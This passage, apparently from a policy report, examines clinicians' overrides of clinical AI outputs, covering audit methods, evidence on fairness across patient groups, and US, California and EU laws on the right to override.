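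CHAI has since gone a little further by including "Define escalation and override paths" among the first steps in a July summary of its guidance for hospitals and clinics, *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026). Each organisation still decides where those paths lead. The union, National Nurses United, is more definite in its own principles and holds that nurses and other clinicians should be able to override AI within their scope of practice.

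CHAI's risk-rating tool treats human oversight as a safeguard, giving an AI system the lowest risk rating on that item if a relevant expert always reviews its output before anyone acts. But participants in Choudhury and colleagues' study reviewed every recommendation and accepted half of the wrong ones. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) similarly warn in *AI Safety in Health Systems* that automation bias can lead reviewers to rely too much on what they are supposed to check.

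Joyce and colleagues also describe one of the more detailed review systems, at Duke Health in North Carolina. Staff who report a safety incident can flag that AI was involved. A clinical reviewer, a monitor from the AI governance team and the people responsible for the tool then join the usual investigation. The reviewer records what happened, how severe it was, its root cause and what could have happened, even if nobody was hurt. Serious events go to the leaders of AI governance.

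This process can find dangerous failures, but it starts only when somebody reports a problem. If a clinician accepts a wrong output and nobody notices the error, nobody will report it, and most successful overrides wouldn't lead to a report either. A hospital that wants to know whether its overrides help patients has to search for both kinds of case.

### Two wards with the same override rate

Hospitals can easily count overrides, which makes the override rate a tempting target. Suppose two wards each receive 1,000 outputs from the same model, and 180 of the outputs on each ward are wrong. Staff on both wards override 20% of them:

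| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 200 | 200 |
| Right overrides | 150 | 50 |
| Wrong overrides | 50 | 150 |
| Wrong acceptances | 30 | 130 |
| **Total wrong decisions** | **80** | **280** |

Following every output would have led to 180 wrong decisions. Ward A's overrides therefore prevent 100 errors, while ward B's add 100.

Suppose the hospital tells both wards to halve their override rates, and they do so without becoming more selective. Wrong decisions fall from 280 to 230 in Ward B but rise from 80 to 130 in Ward A, because Ward A's staff now let through 75 errors that they used to catch. A target for more overrides would instead help Ward A and hurt Ward B.

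A reviewer could tell the wards apart by drawing 40 overrides at random from each and working out which were correct. She should find about 30 correct overrides on ward A and 10 on ward B. Allowing for chance, that would put the true share of correct overrides at about 60% to 86% on ward A and 14% to 40% on ward B.

She also needs a sample of the outputs that staff accepted, to estimate how many were wrongly accepted. Wrong acceptances are harder to find because they are spread among 800 accepted outputs. A sample of 40 from each ward would contain only one or two on ward A and six or seven on ward B, too few for a reliable estimate. With 200 from each ward, she should find about eight on ward A and 33 on ward B. If the tool raises alerts, the sample should include some patients for whom no alert appeared.

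The two samples cover different fractions of the records, so she has to scale them up separately. On ward A, each sampled override represents five overrides, and each sampled acceptance represents four acceptances. If she found ten wrong overrides and eight wrong acceptances, she would estimate about 82 wrong decisions in all, close to the true 80.

Deciding what was right is harder, because reviewers can disagree with each other or, as may have happened at Penda, be influenced by the AI's advice. A fairer audit would have two reviewers assess each case before they learn what the AI recommended or what the clinician did. They should then judge the clinician's decision by what the clinician could have known at the time, and use later test results to establish whether the AI's output was correct. Overrides made because the patient declined the treatment should be counted separately.

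To review overrides, the hospital has to keep the output as the clinician saw it, the model version, the reason given for the override and the final decision. The record should also identify the patient, so that reviewers can check whether overrides are right equally often across patient groups.

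## Do overrides make care fairer or less fair?

Overrides can improve a hospital's decisions on average and still leave one group of patients worse off. Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, argue that fairness should be judged by the final decision, because that is what affects a patient's health. Most research on fairness in machine learning instead compares an algorithm's error rates between groups. In Grote and Keeling's view, a fair algorithm doesn't guarantee fair care, because a clinician may introduce bias when she interprets or overrides it. She may also correct a biased algorithm, so care can be fair even when the algorithm is not.

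### Testing the argument on knee pain

Grote and Keeling use arthritis of the knee as an example. Doctors often grade its severity from X-rays on a scale from the 1960s that was based on a white British population. Black patients in the US tend to have more pain than white patients with the same grade. Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained an algorithm on X-rays and pain reports from a more diverse group of patients, and it accounted for much more of this difference in pain than the scale did. They acknowledged that the algorithm might be biased against white patients.

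Grote and Keeling assume, for the sake of argument, that it is. In their example, the clinician is right for 90% of white patients and 70% of Black patients, and the algorithm is the reverse. The last row of the table adds a case of a clinician who never defers:

| Who decides | Black patients diagnosed correctly | White patients diagnosed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 70% | 90% |
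| Algorithm alone | 90% | 70% |
| The two average their judgements | 80% | 80% |
| Clinician defers when she is unsure and the algorithm is confident | 90% | 90% |
| Clinician is equally sure about everyone and never defers | 70% | 90% |

In the fourth row, a biased algorithm contributes to fair decisions, but this happens only if the clinician is less confident about the patients she tends to misjudge. If she learned on a scale that works poorly for Black patients, she may not know that she misjudges them. She would then override the algorithm where it is most useful, and her patients would fare as they did without it.

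A hospital could also get 90% for both groups by having the algorithm diagnose Black patients and the clinician diagnose white ones. Grote and Keeling reject this because they consider it degrading and because the clinician would have no reason to confront her own bias.

Equal accuracy can't be all that matters, because an arrangement that is right for 85% of Black patients and 90% of white patients is less equal than averaging but better for both groups. Grote and Keeling allow for this by judging arrangements on patients' health and satisfaction as well as on fairness. They also warn that a more accurate pain score may not lead to better treatment. If the extra pain comes from stress or heavy physical work, more knee surgery could do harm.

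### The same override rate with opposite effects

Suppose 100 patients in group A and 100 in group B all need to see a specialist. An older program recommends referral for 90 patients in group A but only 70 in group B. A newer one recommends it for 90 in each. With either program, doctors override 20 of the 200 outputs:

| | Older program, group A | Older program, group B | Newer program, group A | Newer program, group B |
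|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program recommends referral | 90 | 70 | 90 | 90 |
| Doctors add a referral | 3 | 13 | 6 | 1 |
| Doctors cancel a referral | 3 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| **Patients referred** | **90** | **82** | **94** | **80** |

Overrides shrink the older program's gap from 20 patients to 8, but they create a gap of 14 with the newer program, which had none. Doctors mostly add referrals that group B needs when they override the older program, and mostly cancel such referrals when they override the newer one. The override rate would not reveal this problem, even broken down by group, because it is 10% overall with both programs and doctors override more outputs for group B in both cases.

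Doctors can make care less fair by overriding AI outputs, even without intending to. Grote and Keeling cite a study by Hoffman and colleagues that found clinicians who wrongly believed Black people were less sensitive to pain. A doctor with that belief would more often mistake a correct recommendation about a Black patient's pain for a false alarm.

Doctors can also be justified in overriding at different rates for different groups. *Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020) considers a test that detects 80% of cases and correctly clears 80% of healthy people. In a group where 20% of people have the disease, half of the positive results are correct. In a group where 30% have it, about 63% are correct. A doctor therefore has more reason to doubt a positive result in the first group, and requiring equal override rates would lead to worse decisions.

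When disease rates differ between two groups, a hospital has to choose between equal error rates and equally reliable results, because only a perfect test could have both. In Paulus and Kent's example, making a positive result equally reliable in both groups would mean letting the false alarm rate in the second group rise from 20% to about 39%.

Paulus and Kent argue that fairness matters most when all patients would want the same decision, such as being given a scarce place in a programme or not being committed to a psychiatric ward against their will. A patient deciding on a biopsy mainly wants an accurate answer, but an algorithm that is less accurate for her group can still harm her.

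### How much of an algorithm's bias did doctors correct?

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a health system where doctors had a chance to correct a biased algorithm. The algorithm helped choose patients for a programme that offered extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

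The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score where the system automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers to care, lower trust and discrimination could contribute to the lower spending.

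The system automatically identified only the top 3% of patients. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, their primary care doctor received information from their records and a prompt to consider enrolling them. Doctors could therefore have favoured the sicker patients among those with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues compared actual enrolment with what other ways of choosing the same number of patients would have produced:

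| How patients are chosen | Share of enrolled patients who are Black |
|---|---|
| Highest predicted costs | 17.2% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% |
| **Actual enrolment** | **19.2%** |
| Most predicted illnesses among patients with similar scores | 26.9% |
| Most predicted illnesses overall | 29.2% |

Actual enrolment was 0.9 percentage points above random choice, about a tenth of the gain from choosing the sickest patients at each score. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.83). Enrolment also depended on factors such as the patient's clinic and insurance, so doctors may have had less freedom than the table suggests.

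Doctors probably corrected so little partly because they see patients one at a time, and the bias becomes obvious only when someone compares many patients with the same score. Changing what the algorithm predicted was far more effective. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the researchers trained a model to predict costs, and 26.7% when they trained one to predict chronic illnesses.

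### Biased advice as an instruction or a description

Advice from a biased AI can also distort decisions that would otherwise have been fair. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 members of the public in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022). Participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. They could send medical help or call the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought the man might become violent. The researchers randomly varied each man's race and whether the summary indicated that he was Muslim.

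Some participants received no AI advice. Others saw advice from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The researchers trained one version to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice was either an instruction to call the police or a flag describing a risk of violence. The table gives the clinicians' odds of calling the police for one group of men relative to another, with 95% confidence intervals. A value of 1 means no difference.

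| Advice | African-American men compared with white men | Muslim men compared with men whose religion was not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) |
| Biased instruction | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) |
| Biased flag | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) |

Biased instructions made clinicians' decisions unequal. They had a similar effect on members of the public, so medical expertise gave little protection. With flags instead of instructions, decisions did not clearly differ between groups of men. But the intervals are wide, and the one for African-American men includes an effect as large as that of the instructions.

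There is stronger evidence that clinicians followed flags less than instructions. A biased instruction to call the police almost tripled the odds that a clinician would do so (odds ratio 2.82), while a biased flag had no measurable effect (odds ratio 0.87). Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians ignored the biased flags because they appeared unreasonably often. If so, clinicians may have noticed that there were too many warnings but not that they were racially biased.

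Flags also made good advice less influential. When the model was unbiased, an instruction raised the odds of calling the police by 174%, while a flag raised them by only 57%. If a hospital replaces instructions with flags, its clinicians may therefore accept bad advice less often but also override good advice more often.

The clinicians' fair decisions without AI may not reflect how they behave at work. The summaries stated race explicitly, which could have made participants more careful. Adam and colleagues note that indicating race through a name, voice or photograph might have revealed more bias.

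### Do physicians respond differently to the same advice?

A physician might follow an AI's advice for one patient and reject the same advice for another. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, looked for this among 50 US physicians. Each watched a video of an actor who described feeling tired and breathless after a walk, possible signs of a heart problem. The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to see a white man and half to see a Black woman, and both actors used the same script.

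The physicians answered four questions about risk and treatment. After each answer, they could revise it with help from GPT-4. For two questions they read a prepared response, and for the other two they questioned the model themselves.

| Patient in the video | Correct before GPT-4 | Correct after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% |

Scores rose by about 18 percentage points in both groups, and the small difference between their gains could easily be due to chance (P = 0.88). Goh and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 improved decisions without introducing or worsening bias in this scenario.

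The result is reassuring but narrow. With one case and 25 physicians per video, the study could have missed a meaningful difference. Race and sex also changed together, so if physicians followed advice less for Black patients but more for women, the two effects could have cancelled out. A researcher watched over a video call, which may have made the physicians more careful.

Before using GPT-4, the physicians were more accurate with the Black woman, the opposite of what an earlier study with the same videos had found. The gap was 16 points before they used GPT-4 and 15 points after, so physicians can respond equally to good advice while an existing inequality persists.

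### What happens outside experiments?

There is very little field data on how often clinicians override AI outputs for different groups of patients. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* (Okwei, 2026) cites a review in which only 5 of 84 studies of surgical decision support analyzed equity at all. The largest recent dataset covers reminders and warnings based on clinical guidelines, not AI outputs.

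Viswanadham, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates*, analysed 2.85 million of these alerts from primary care clinics in New York, covering one year before the COVID-19 pandemic and one year from July 2021. Clinicians acted on 14.65% of alerts. After adjustment for the alert and the clinician, the patient's race made no significant difference to whether they acted. Clinicians were about 6% less likely to act on alerts for women, or roughly one fewer action per 100 alerts.

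Larger differences arose earlier, in which alerts appeared for each patient. Relative to preventive-care alerts, medication alerts appeared less than half as often for Black patients as for white patients. Some differences are medically reasonable. For example, women need some screening tests that men don't. But when the system fails to show a useful alert, the patient is at a disadvantage even if clinicians respond fairly to the alerts they see.

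These data also can't show whether clinicians made the right decisions. More than 60% of the alerts had no record of how they were resolved, so Viswanadham and colleagues could not always tell whether a clinician had overridden an alert or the system had removed it.

Smaller datasets can include too few patients from one racial group to compare override rates reliably. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes might affect how they process a painkiller. Clinicians overrode 37% of the warnings for white patients and neither of the two for Black patients. With only two warnings, the true override rate for Black patients could be anywhere from 0% to about 84%.

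Clinicians can also respond unequally to a simple measurement. *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation* describes an analysis of 3.5 million emergency visits in which Black patients received less follow-up than white patients with the same blood oxygen readings. Blood oxygen sensors tend to overestimate oxygen in people with darker skin, so the Black patients may have been sicker than their readings suggested. If so, even equal follow-up would have been too little.

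Other professions provide more direct evidence that people override algorithms selectively. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) reports that Kentucky judges deciding whom to release before trial were more likely to override low-risk scores for Black defendants. A sentencing study by Stevenson and Doleac, described in *Man and machine* (2026), found that departures from algorithmic advice tended to mean longer sentences for Black defendants. Judges may have had relevant information that the researchers lacked, so these patterns do not prove bias in any individual case.

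A randomised trial in child protection was more encouraging. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied 4,681 reports of possible abuse or neglect. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For a random selection of families, the team could consult a score that predicted the risk of a child entering foster care, but was free to ignore it. Access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21%. Workers with the score also investigated low-scoring Black children less often, which brought their investigation rate closer to that of other low-scoring children.

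Grimon and Mills estimate that workers using the algorithm made better and fairer decisions than the algorithm would have made alone. That comparison relies on a simulation, because the agency could not let the algorithm decide. Only 4% of the children were Black, so the racial findings are uncertain. Grimon and Mills think the combination may have worked because the teams discussed each case and had information that the algorithm lacked. A doctor who dismisses an alert alone in a few seconds may have neither advantage.

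### Uniform rules

A guideline could reduce selective overrides by requiring clinicians to respond to an output the same way for every patient. *Mitigation of Racial and Ethnic Differences in Chlamydia and Gonorrhea Testing* (Pickett, Cafferty and colleagues, 2025) compared two alerts in six US children's emergency departments. At the start, the odds of testing were 2.1 times as high for Black teenagers and young adults as for white ones.

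One alert displayed the patient's risk, based on a questionnaire, with instructions to discuss testing and order it if the patient agreed. The racial gap persisted with this alert. The other, which left less to the clinician's judgement, displayed only that the patient had asked for a test. Among patients who triggered it, the gap disappeared. But the departments used the alerts at different times, and the second also followed a message to patients about why testing matters, so Pickett and colleagues could not isolate the effect of clinicians' discretion.

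Under the simpler process, clinicians who order a test without asking about a patient's sexual history may miss a pregnancy risk or signs of trafficking. The process also didn't remove all unequal treatment, because staff offered the questionnaire to some ethnic groups more often than others.

Wong, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Elimination of a Threefold Racial Disparity in Aspirin Recommendation*, report a similar benefit from software that prompts doctors to recommend aspirin to pregnant patients at risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. They compared periods four years apart, so other changes in care may have contributed.

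Uniform rules do the most damage when the algorithm is biased. Human decisions vary, so a patient who meets one biased clinician may meet a fairer one next time, whereas an algorithm repeats its bias with every patient. In simulations from *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making*, highly biased algorithmic advice could therefore lead to worse outcomes than equally biased human advice. Requiring doctors to follow the cost-based scores in Obermeyer and colleagues' study would have removed the little discretion that could have helped sicker Black patients.

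### Recorded reasons

A hospital could instead let clinicians override outputs but require them to record why. Reviewers could then check whether clinicians give a vague reason, such as "patient unlikely to attend", more often for one group of patients. But recording every reason takes time, and the reason a clinician writes down may not be the one that influenced her.

Recording reasons only for overrides would also miss the problem in Adam and colleagues' experiment, where clinicians acted unfairly by following the AI. It could worsen that problem, because accepting biased advice would take less effort than rejecting it. For decisions with serious consequences, such as calling the police, a hospital could ask clinicians for a reason whether they follow the AI or override it.

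### Audits by patient group

Auditing overrides doesn't restrict clinicians in advance, but it requires a lot of data. Suppose 20% of overrides are wrong in one group and 30% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, reviewers would need to assess about 290 overrides from each group. If the smaller group makes up 12% of patients and clinicians override 10% of outputs, the hospital would have to collect about 24,000 outputs to get 290 overrides from that group. Small hospitals would probably need to pool their records with other hospitals that use the same tool.

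Reviewers should compare wrong overrides and wrong acceptances among patients with similar medical needs. They should also count errors that deny care separately from errors that lead to unnecessary care. In the referral example, they would then see that doctors were cancelling referrals that patients in group B needed. Viswanadham and colleagues recommend also checking which alerts each group receives.

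To address any gap, Viswanadham and colleagues favour changes that apply to everyone, such as better-timed alerts and feedback that compares clinicians with their peers, over instructions to treat patients differently by race or sex. These changes are easier to defend, but they may not remove a gap that comes from the algorithm's own data. In Obermeyer and colleagues' study, training the model to predict illness instead of cost was the more effective remedy.

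## Do clinicians have a legal right to override AI?

Congress has passed no law that gives American clinicians a right to override AI. In August 2026 California's legislature passed a bill to stop employers from punishing clinicians for overriding AI, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Another California law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires employers to let clinicians use their own judgement. From August 2028, the European Union will require the makers of most medical AI to let users override it.

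People use "right to override" to mean three things. The cancer nurse at UC Davis who thought a sepsis alert was wrong needed a way to override it, such as a button on the screen or a physician who would answer the phone. She also needed protection, so that her employer could not discipline her for overriding it. And as a registered nurse, she had a duty to exercise her own judgement, whatever the software recommended.

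A law can provide any of these without the others. A duty without protection leaves a clinician worst off, because her licensing board can hold her responsible for following a bad output and her employer can punish her for rejecting it.

### The Right to Override Act

Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* (2025), S. 2997, in the US Senate in October 2025. It would give professionals a way to override AI outputs, protect them when they do so, and forbid employers to substitute AI outputs for a professional's independent judgement.

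The *Right to Override Act* defines clinical AI broadly, as any technology that uses algorithms or models to support decisions and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. The algorithms or models can come from clinical guidelines or from training data, so fixed-rule drug alerts would count. Overriding an output means making a decision contrary to it. The bill applies to anyone who employs or pays a health professional, including hospitals, school nurses' offices and health insurers.

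Each of these employers would need a policy that lets professionals override an output "in a timely manner" when they judge that this is appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. A rule that requires a nurse to find a supervisor first might not comply, because finding one could take too long. Software that blocks an order with no way to override it would not comply either, even in the rare cases where Strom thought a hard stop made sense.

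The right extends only as far as the professional's scope of practice. A nurse could refuse to carry out a recommendation she thought dangerous, but she could not order a different drug if only a physician may do that. The definition of an override also may not cover every refusal. Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse, objected to the fluids in the sepsis protocol, not to the alert. If the software had recommended the fluids, his refusal would be an override. If it had only flagged sepsis and the fluids came from the hospital's protocol, the bill might not protect him.

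Employers would have to train staff in how to use the AI, when and how to override it, how its developers built it and where it may be biased. They would also need a clinical AI committee that meets at least every three months, with at least as many ordinary staff as managers and a seat for any union.

The bill's rule on records is harder to assess. It would bar employers from sharing data on how often a particular professional follows or rejects AI outputs, or how often a group does if it is small enough for others to work out who is in it. The bill makes exceptions for explaining a decision to a patient and for legal proceedings over malpractice, negligence or other breaches of the law. Employers could still review how well the AI performs.

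This privacy would make it harder for a manager to turn override rates into a target. But it could hinder useful feedback, such as when managers at Penda Health showed clinicians how they compared with colleagues. The bill does not define "sharing", so a hospital could not be sure whether it may give a nurse's figures to a coach or an auditor. An audit that compares large wards, with the names removed, should be safe.

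If a professional overrode an output in line with the policy, her employer could not respond by dismissing her, giving her a worse schedule or a bad review, or withdrawing a doctor's admitting privileges. Separate provisions protect people who complain about violations or discuss them with a co-worker.

The Department of Health and Human Services would handle complaints about policies, and the Department of Labor would handle complaints about punishment. The Department of Labor could fine an employer up to $76,987 per violation, or up to $769,870 for repeat violations. A professional could also sue. A court could award her up to three times her losses, plus $5,000 to $20,000 for each act of punishment, and could order her employer to reinstate her while the case continued.

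For complaints to the Department of Labor, the bill uses the burden of proof from a law on aviation whistleblowers. An employee has to show that her override contributed to the punishment. The employer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her without the override.

The bill states explicitly that none of this would protect a clinician from a patient's claim that the override was negligent. LegiScan's *Right to Override Act* (2025) lists no action since the bill was referred to the Senate health committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

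### California's vetoed bill

Assembly member Liz Ortega introduced AB 2575 in February 2026, with the California Nurses Association and the state's labour federation as sponsors. GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) reproduces the final text, which would have protected both workers who rely on an AI output and those who override one.

Protecting clinicians who rely on an AI tool makes sense if their employer chose the tool and told them to use it. A law that protects only overrides also gives an undecided nurse a reason to override, since her employer could punish her for wrongly accepting the AI's output but not for wrongly overriding it.

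The two bills differ in other ways too:

| | Right to Override Act | AB 2575 |
|---|---|---|
| Protected conduct | Overriding an output | Overriding an output or relying on it |
| Link between that conduct and the punishment | It contributed to the punishment (in complaints to the Department of Labor) | It was the sole basis for the punishment |
| Who handles complaints of punishment | Department of Labor, or a federal court | California's Labor Commissioner |
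| Training and a staff committee | Required | Not required |
| Records of individuals' overrides | Employers may not share them, with exceptions | No rule |
| Lawsuits by patients | No change | Developers and hospitals lose one defence |

The lost defence is that a clinician's failure to override the AI broke the causal link between the product and the patient's injury, so the developer or hospital owes nothing. Either could still have argued that the clinician shared the blame.

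The word "solely" makes AB 2575 a much weaker protection. An employer that fired a nurse partly for an override and partly for lateness might have escaped liability. Workers still had to meet the standard of care and follow their employer's written procedures. They did not have to follow procedures that required them to accept AI outputs, since a hospital could otherwise have used one to get around the bill.

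The bill's opponents included the California Hospital Association, the California Medical Association and technology companies. They first objected to an early version that required detailed written notices about each AI tool, usually 90 days before a hospital began to use it. In a March letter quoted in the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), they warned that the bill would "bury clinicians in unworkable disclosure requirements". The final version did not require these notices.

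David Simon of the California Hospital Association raised a second objection, about accountability. He told Capitol Weekly that, as his organisation read the bill, a clinician whose override harmed a patient would be "insulated from remedial actions". Ortega replied that nurses would still have to follow the standard of care. Members of a committee at the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses therapists, had raised a similar worry in April, and lawmakers then added the language about the standard of care, according to the board's *Bill Analysis* (2026).

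That language answers most of Simon's objection, but one kind of case remains difficult. Suppose a nurse dismisses a sepsis alert without examining the patient, who then deteriorates. The hospital disciplines her for failing to examine him, but she says it is really punishing her for overriding the alert. Both sides are describing the same act, so someone has to decide whether the hospital's stated reason is genuine. That may depend on whether a competent nurse would have examined him.

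Newsom based his veto message on this problem. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) reports that he considered the "solely" test impractical and thought the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. The bill had tried to avoid the difficulty by stating that the commissioner need not rule on whether the worker met those standards. But in a case like the nurse's, it would be hard to determine the employer's motive without examining the quality of her care.

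Newsom's message does not mention the lost defence, as Azra Bihorac points out in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). It therefore doesn't show whether he would sign a bill that contained only that part.

California already bars health facilities from retaliating against staff who raise concerns about the quality of care, so National Nurses United went too far when its statement, carried by Targeted News Service, called the veto a green light for hospitals to discipline nurses who override unsafe AI. But a nurse who acts against an alert without making a complaint may find it harder to use that protection.

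### What California did enact

On the day of the veto, Newsom signed AB 1979, which the California Nurses Association also sponsored. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* (2026), it requires providers to take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise" independent judgement when an AI output informs care.

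An earlier version of this wording would have required employers to ensure that professionals exercised independent judgement and based no clinical decision solely on an AI output. Under the final wording, a hospital must leave clinicians able to disagree, but it is not in breach merely because a clinician accepts every output without thinking. Clinicians in experiments often accepted wrong advice that they were free to reject, so protecting their ability to disagree is a much weaker safeguard than ensuring that they use their own judgement.

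AB 1979 also forbids providers to let AI independently perform functions reserved for licensed professionals or direct unlicensed staff in performing them. Holland & Knight explain that violations count as unprofessional conduct, which the Medical Board and other professional boards can punish. But a dismissed nurse would gain no remedy comparable to the back pay and reinstatement in the federal bill.

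Another new law, SB 947, may slightly help a clinician who overrides AI from July 2027. It prevents employers from disciplining or dismissing anyone based only on software output. If a hospital's software ranked nurses by how often they overrode alerts and marked one for discipline, a person would have to find other evidence against her before the hospital could discipline her.

Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions won seven of the nine AI bills they had campaigned for. The other two would have protected health care workers.

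### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly requires companies that make "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and stop it safely. That person must also be able to decide not to use it, or to "disregard, override or reverse the output" in a particular case.

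Article 14 also names automation bias, and requires makers to supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to stay aware that they may rely too much on its output, especially when it makes recommendations for people to decide on. Awareness may not be enough, since the AI-trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial still did much worse with flawed advice. The Act does not require makers to show that users catch any particular share of mistakes.

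Article 26 separately requires hospitals and other users to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The requirement of authority should matter to nurses, because a hospital could hardly name a nurse as the overseer of a system and then forbid her to override it. But the Act does not require the overseer to be the nurse at the bedside, and neither article protects an employee from discipline. That protection would have to come from national employment law.

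The Act classes a medical AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and European device law requires an outside body to assess it. Most software that helps diagnose patients or choose their treatment meets this test, including an image reader like the one that marked the spot on the man's lung. Systems for triaging emergency patients also count as high-risk, under a separate list.

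In 2026 the EU postponed these duties. According to the European Parliament, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside products that EU safety law already regulates. The later date applies to radiology tools, diagnostic software and decision support that count as medical devices, according to ICT&health's *The EU AI Omnibus cuts deadlines, but not bureaucracy*.

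Article 14 may also apply less fully in hospitals. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports that the European Commission will be able to limit the Act where the law on medical devices or certain other products already has similar AI requirements.

### How US regulators treat a clinician's ability to check

In US device law, the clinician's independence instead helps determine what the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Under a 2016 statute, decision support software for health professionals is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record or published guidelines. It must support or provide recommendations to a professional. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily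 on the software.

The FDA's guidance, revised in January 2026, explains what that last condition involves. The developer should describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it uses and how well it performed in testing. The software should also show the patient information behind a recommendation, including anything missing. If a decision is too urgent for a clinician to review this information, the software is unlikely to qualify. The revision relaxed the FDA's position on software that offers a single recommendation. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

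The lung-image program fails the first condition, so it is a device no matter how well it explains its results. A language model that answers questions about treatment and displays its sources might not be regulated as a device, in which case the clinician's review takes the place of the FDA's.

That exchange is worthwhile only if clinicians use the opportunity. There is reason to doubt that they will, since explanations did little to protect participants in Jabbour and colleagues' study from a biased AI. The legal condition concerns what the software enables a professional to do. It requires no evidence that she does it and gives her no rights against her employer.

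US anti-discrimination law can require an override. A 2024 federal rule under the Affordable Care Act forbids health providers that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers paper charts and scoring formulas as well as AI. Since May 2025, these providers have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each. If a hospital knows a score underestimates illness in one group, telling clinicians when to disregard it is one way to comply.

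Searching the inputs would miss some biased tools, such as the cost-based algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, which did not use race. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such tools. California's SB 503, in force from January 2027, is based on effects rather than inputs. According to Holland & Knight, it requires developers and providers to make reasonable efforts to identify systems with foreseeable risks of worse access, care or outcomes for a protected group, and providers must keep monitoring those systems.

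### Insurers

Laws on insurers are often stricter than those on hospitals, because insurers can use AI to deny care that a doctor has already recommended. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical professional to personally review each claim or request for prior approval before an insurer denies it as not medically necessary. The reviewer must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. Several other states forbid health plans to make clinical decisions with AI unless a clinician is involved, according to the National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026). The Right to Override Act would also protect the reviewers, since it covers professionals who work for health plans.

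### The case for protecting overrides

Ortega argued that employers press health workers to defer to AI systems that may be opaque, wrong or biased, and that the workers then risk being blamed when the systems fail. Hospitals replied that no such pressure exists. In an August letter to state senators, the California Hospital Association (2026) and its allies wrote that health professionals already keep full oversight. National Nurses United's surveys suggest otherwise, as many nurses reported that they could not change AI scores, though neither side is neutral.

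Protecting overrides is justified even if clinicians are no more accurate than AI. A hospital that punishes staff for disagreeing with AI loses correct overrides as well as mistaken ones, and it learns less about where its software fails. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult suggests that many overrides are mistakes. Both American bills would have stopped hospitals from punishing staff simply for disagreeing, but hospitals could still have investigated mistaken overrides, retrained staff and disciplined real negligence.

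Doctors and nurses disagree on whether a law is needed. California's nurses sponsored AB 2575, while the state's medical association opposed it. Physicians seldom need permission to override software, so they may have less to gain from a new right and more reason to worry about the rules that come with it. The AMA prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to stress that AI should assist clinicians, not replace them, but its October 2026 framework on AI agents does not require that anyone be able to overrule the agents.

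### The case against requiring a clinician

A right to override matters only if a clinician is involved, and some reformers want the law to stop requiring one. Ezekiel Emanuel has argued in *JAMA* that adding physicians to a superior AI lowers accuracy. With Bergman and Wachter, he has also proposed that autonomous clinical AI should have its own licence. The Cicero Institute, a policy group in Texas, has drafted a model bill that would let AI work without a clinician in states that adopt it.

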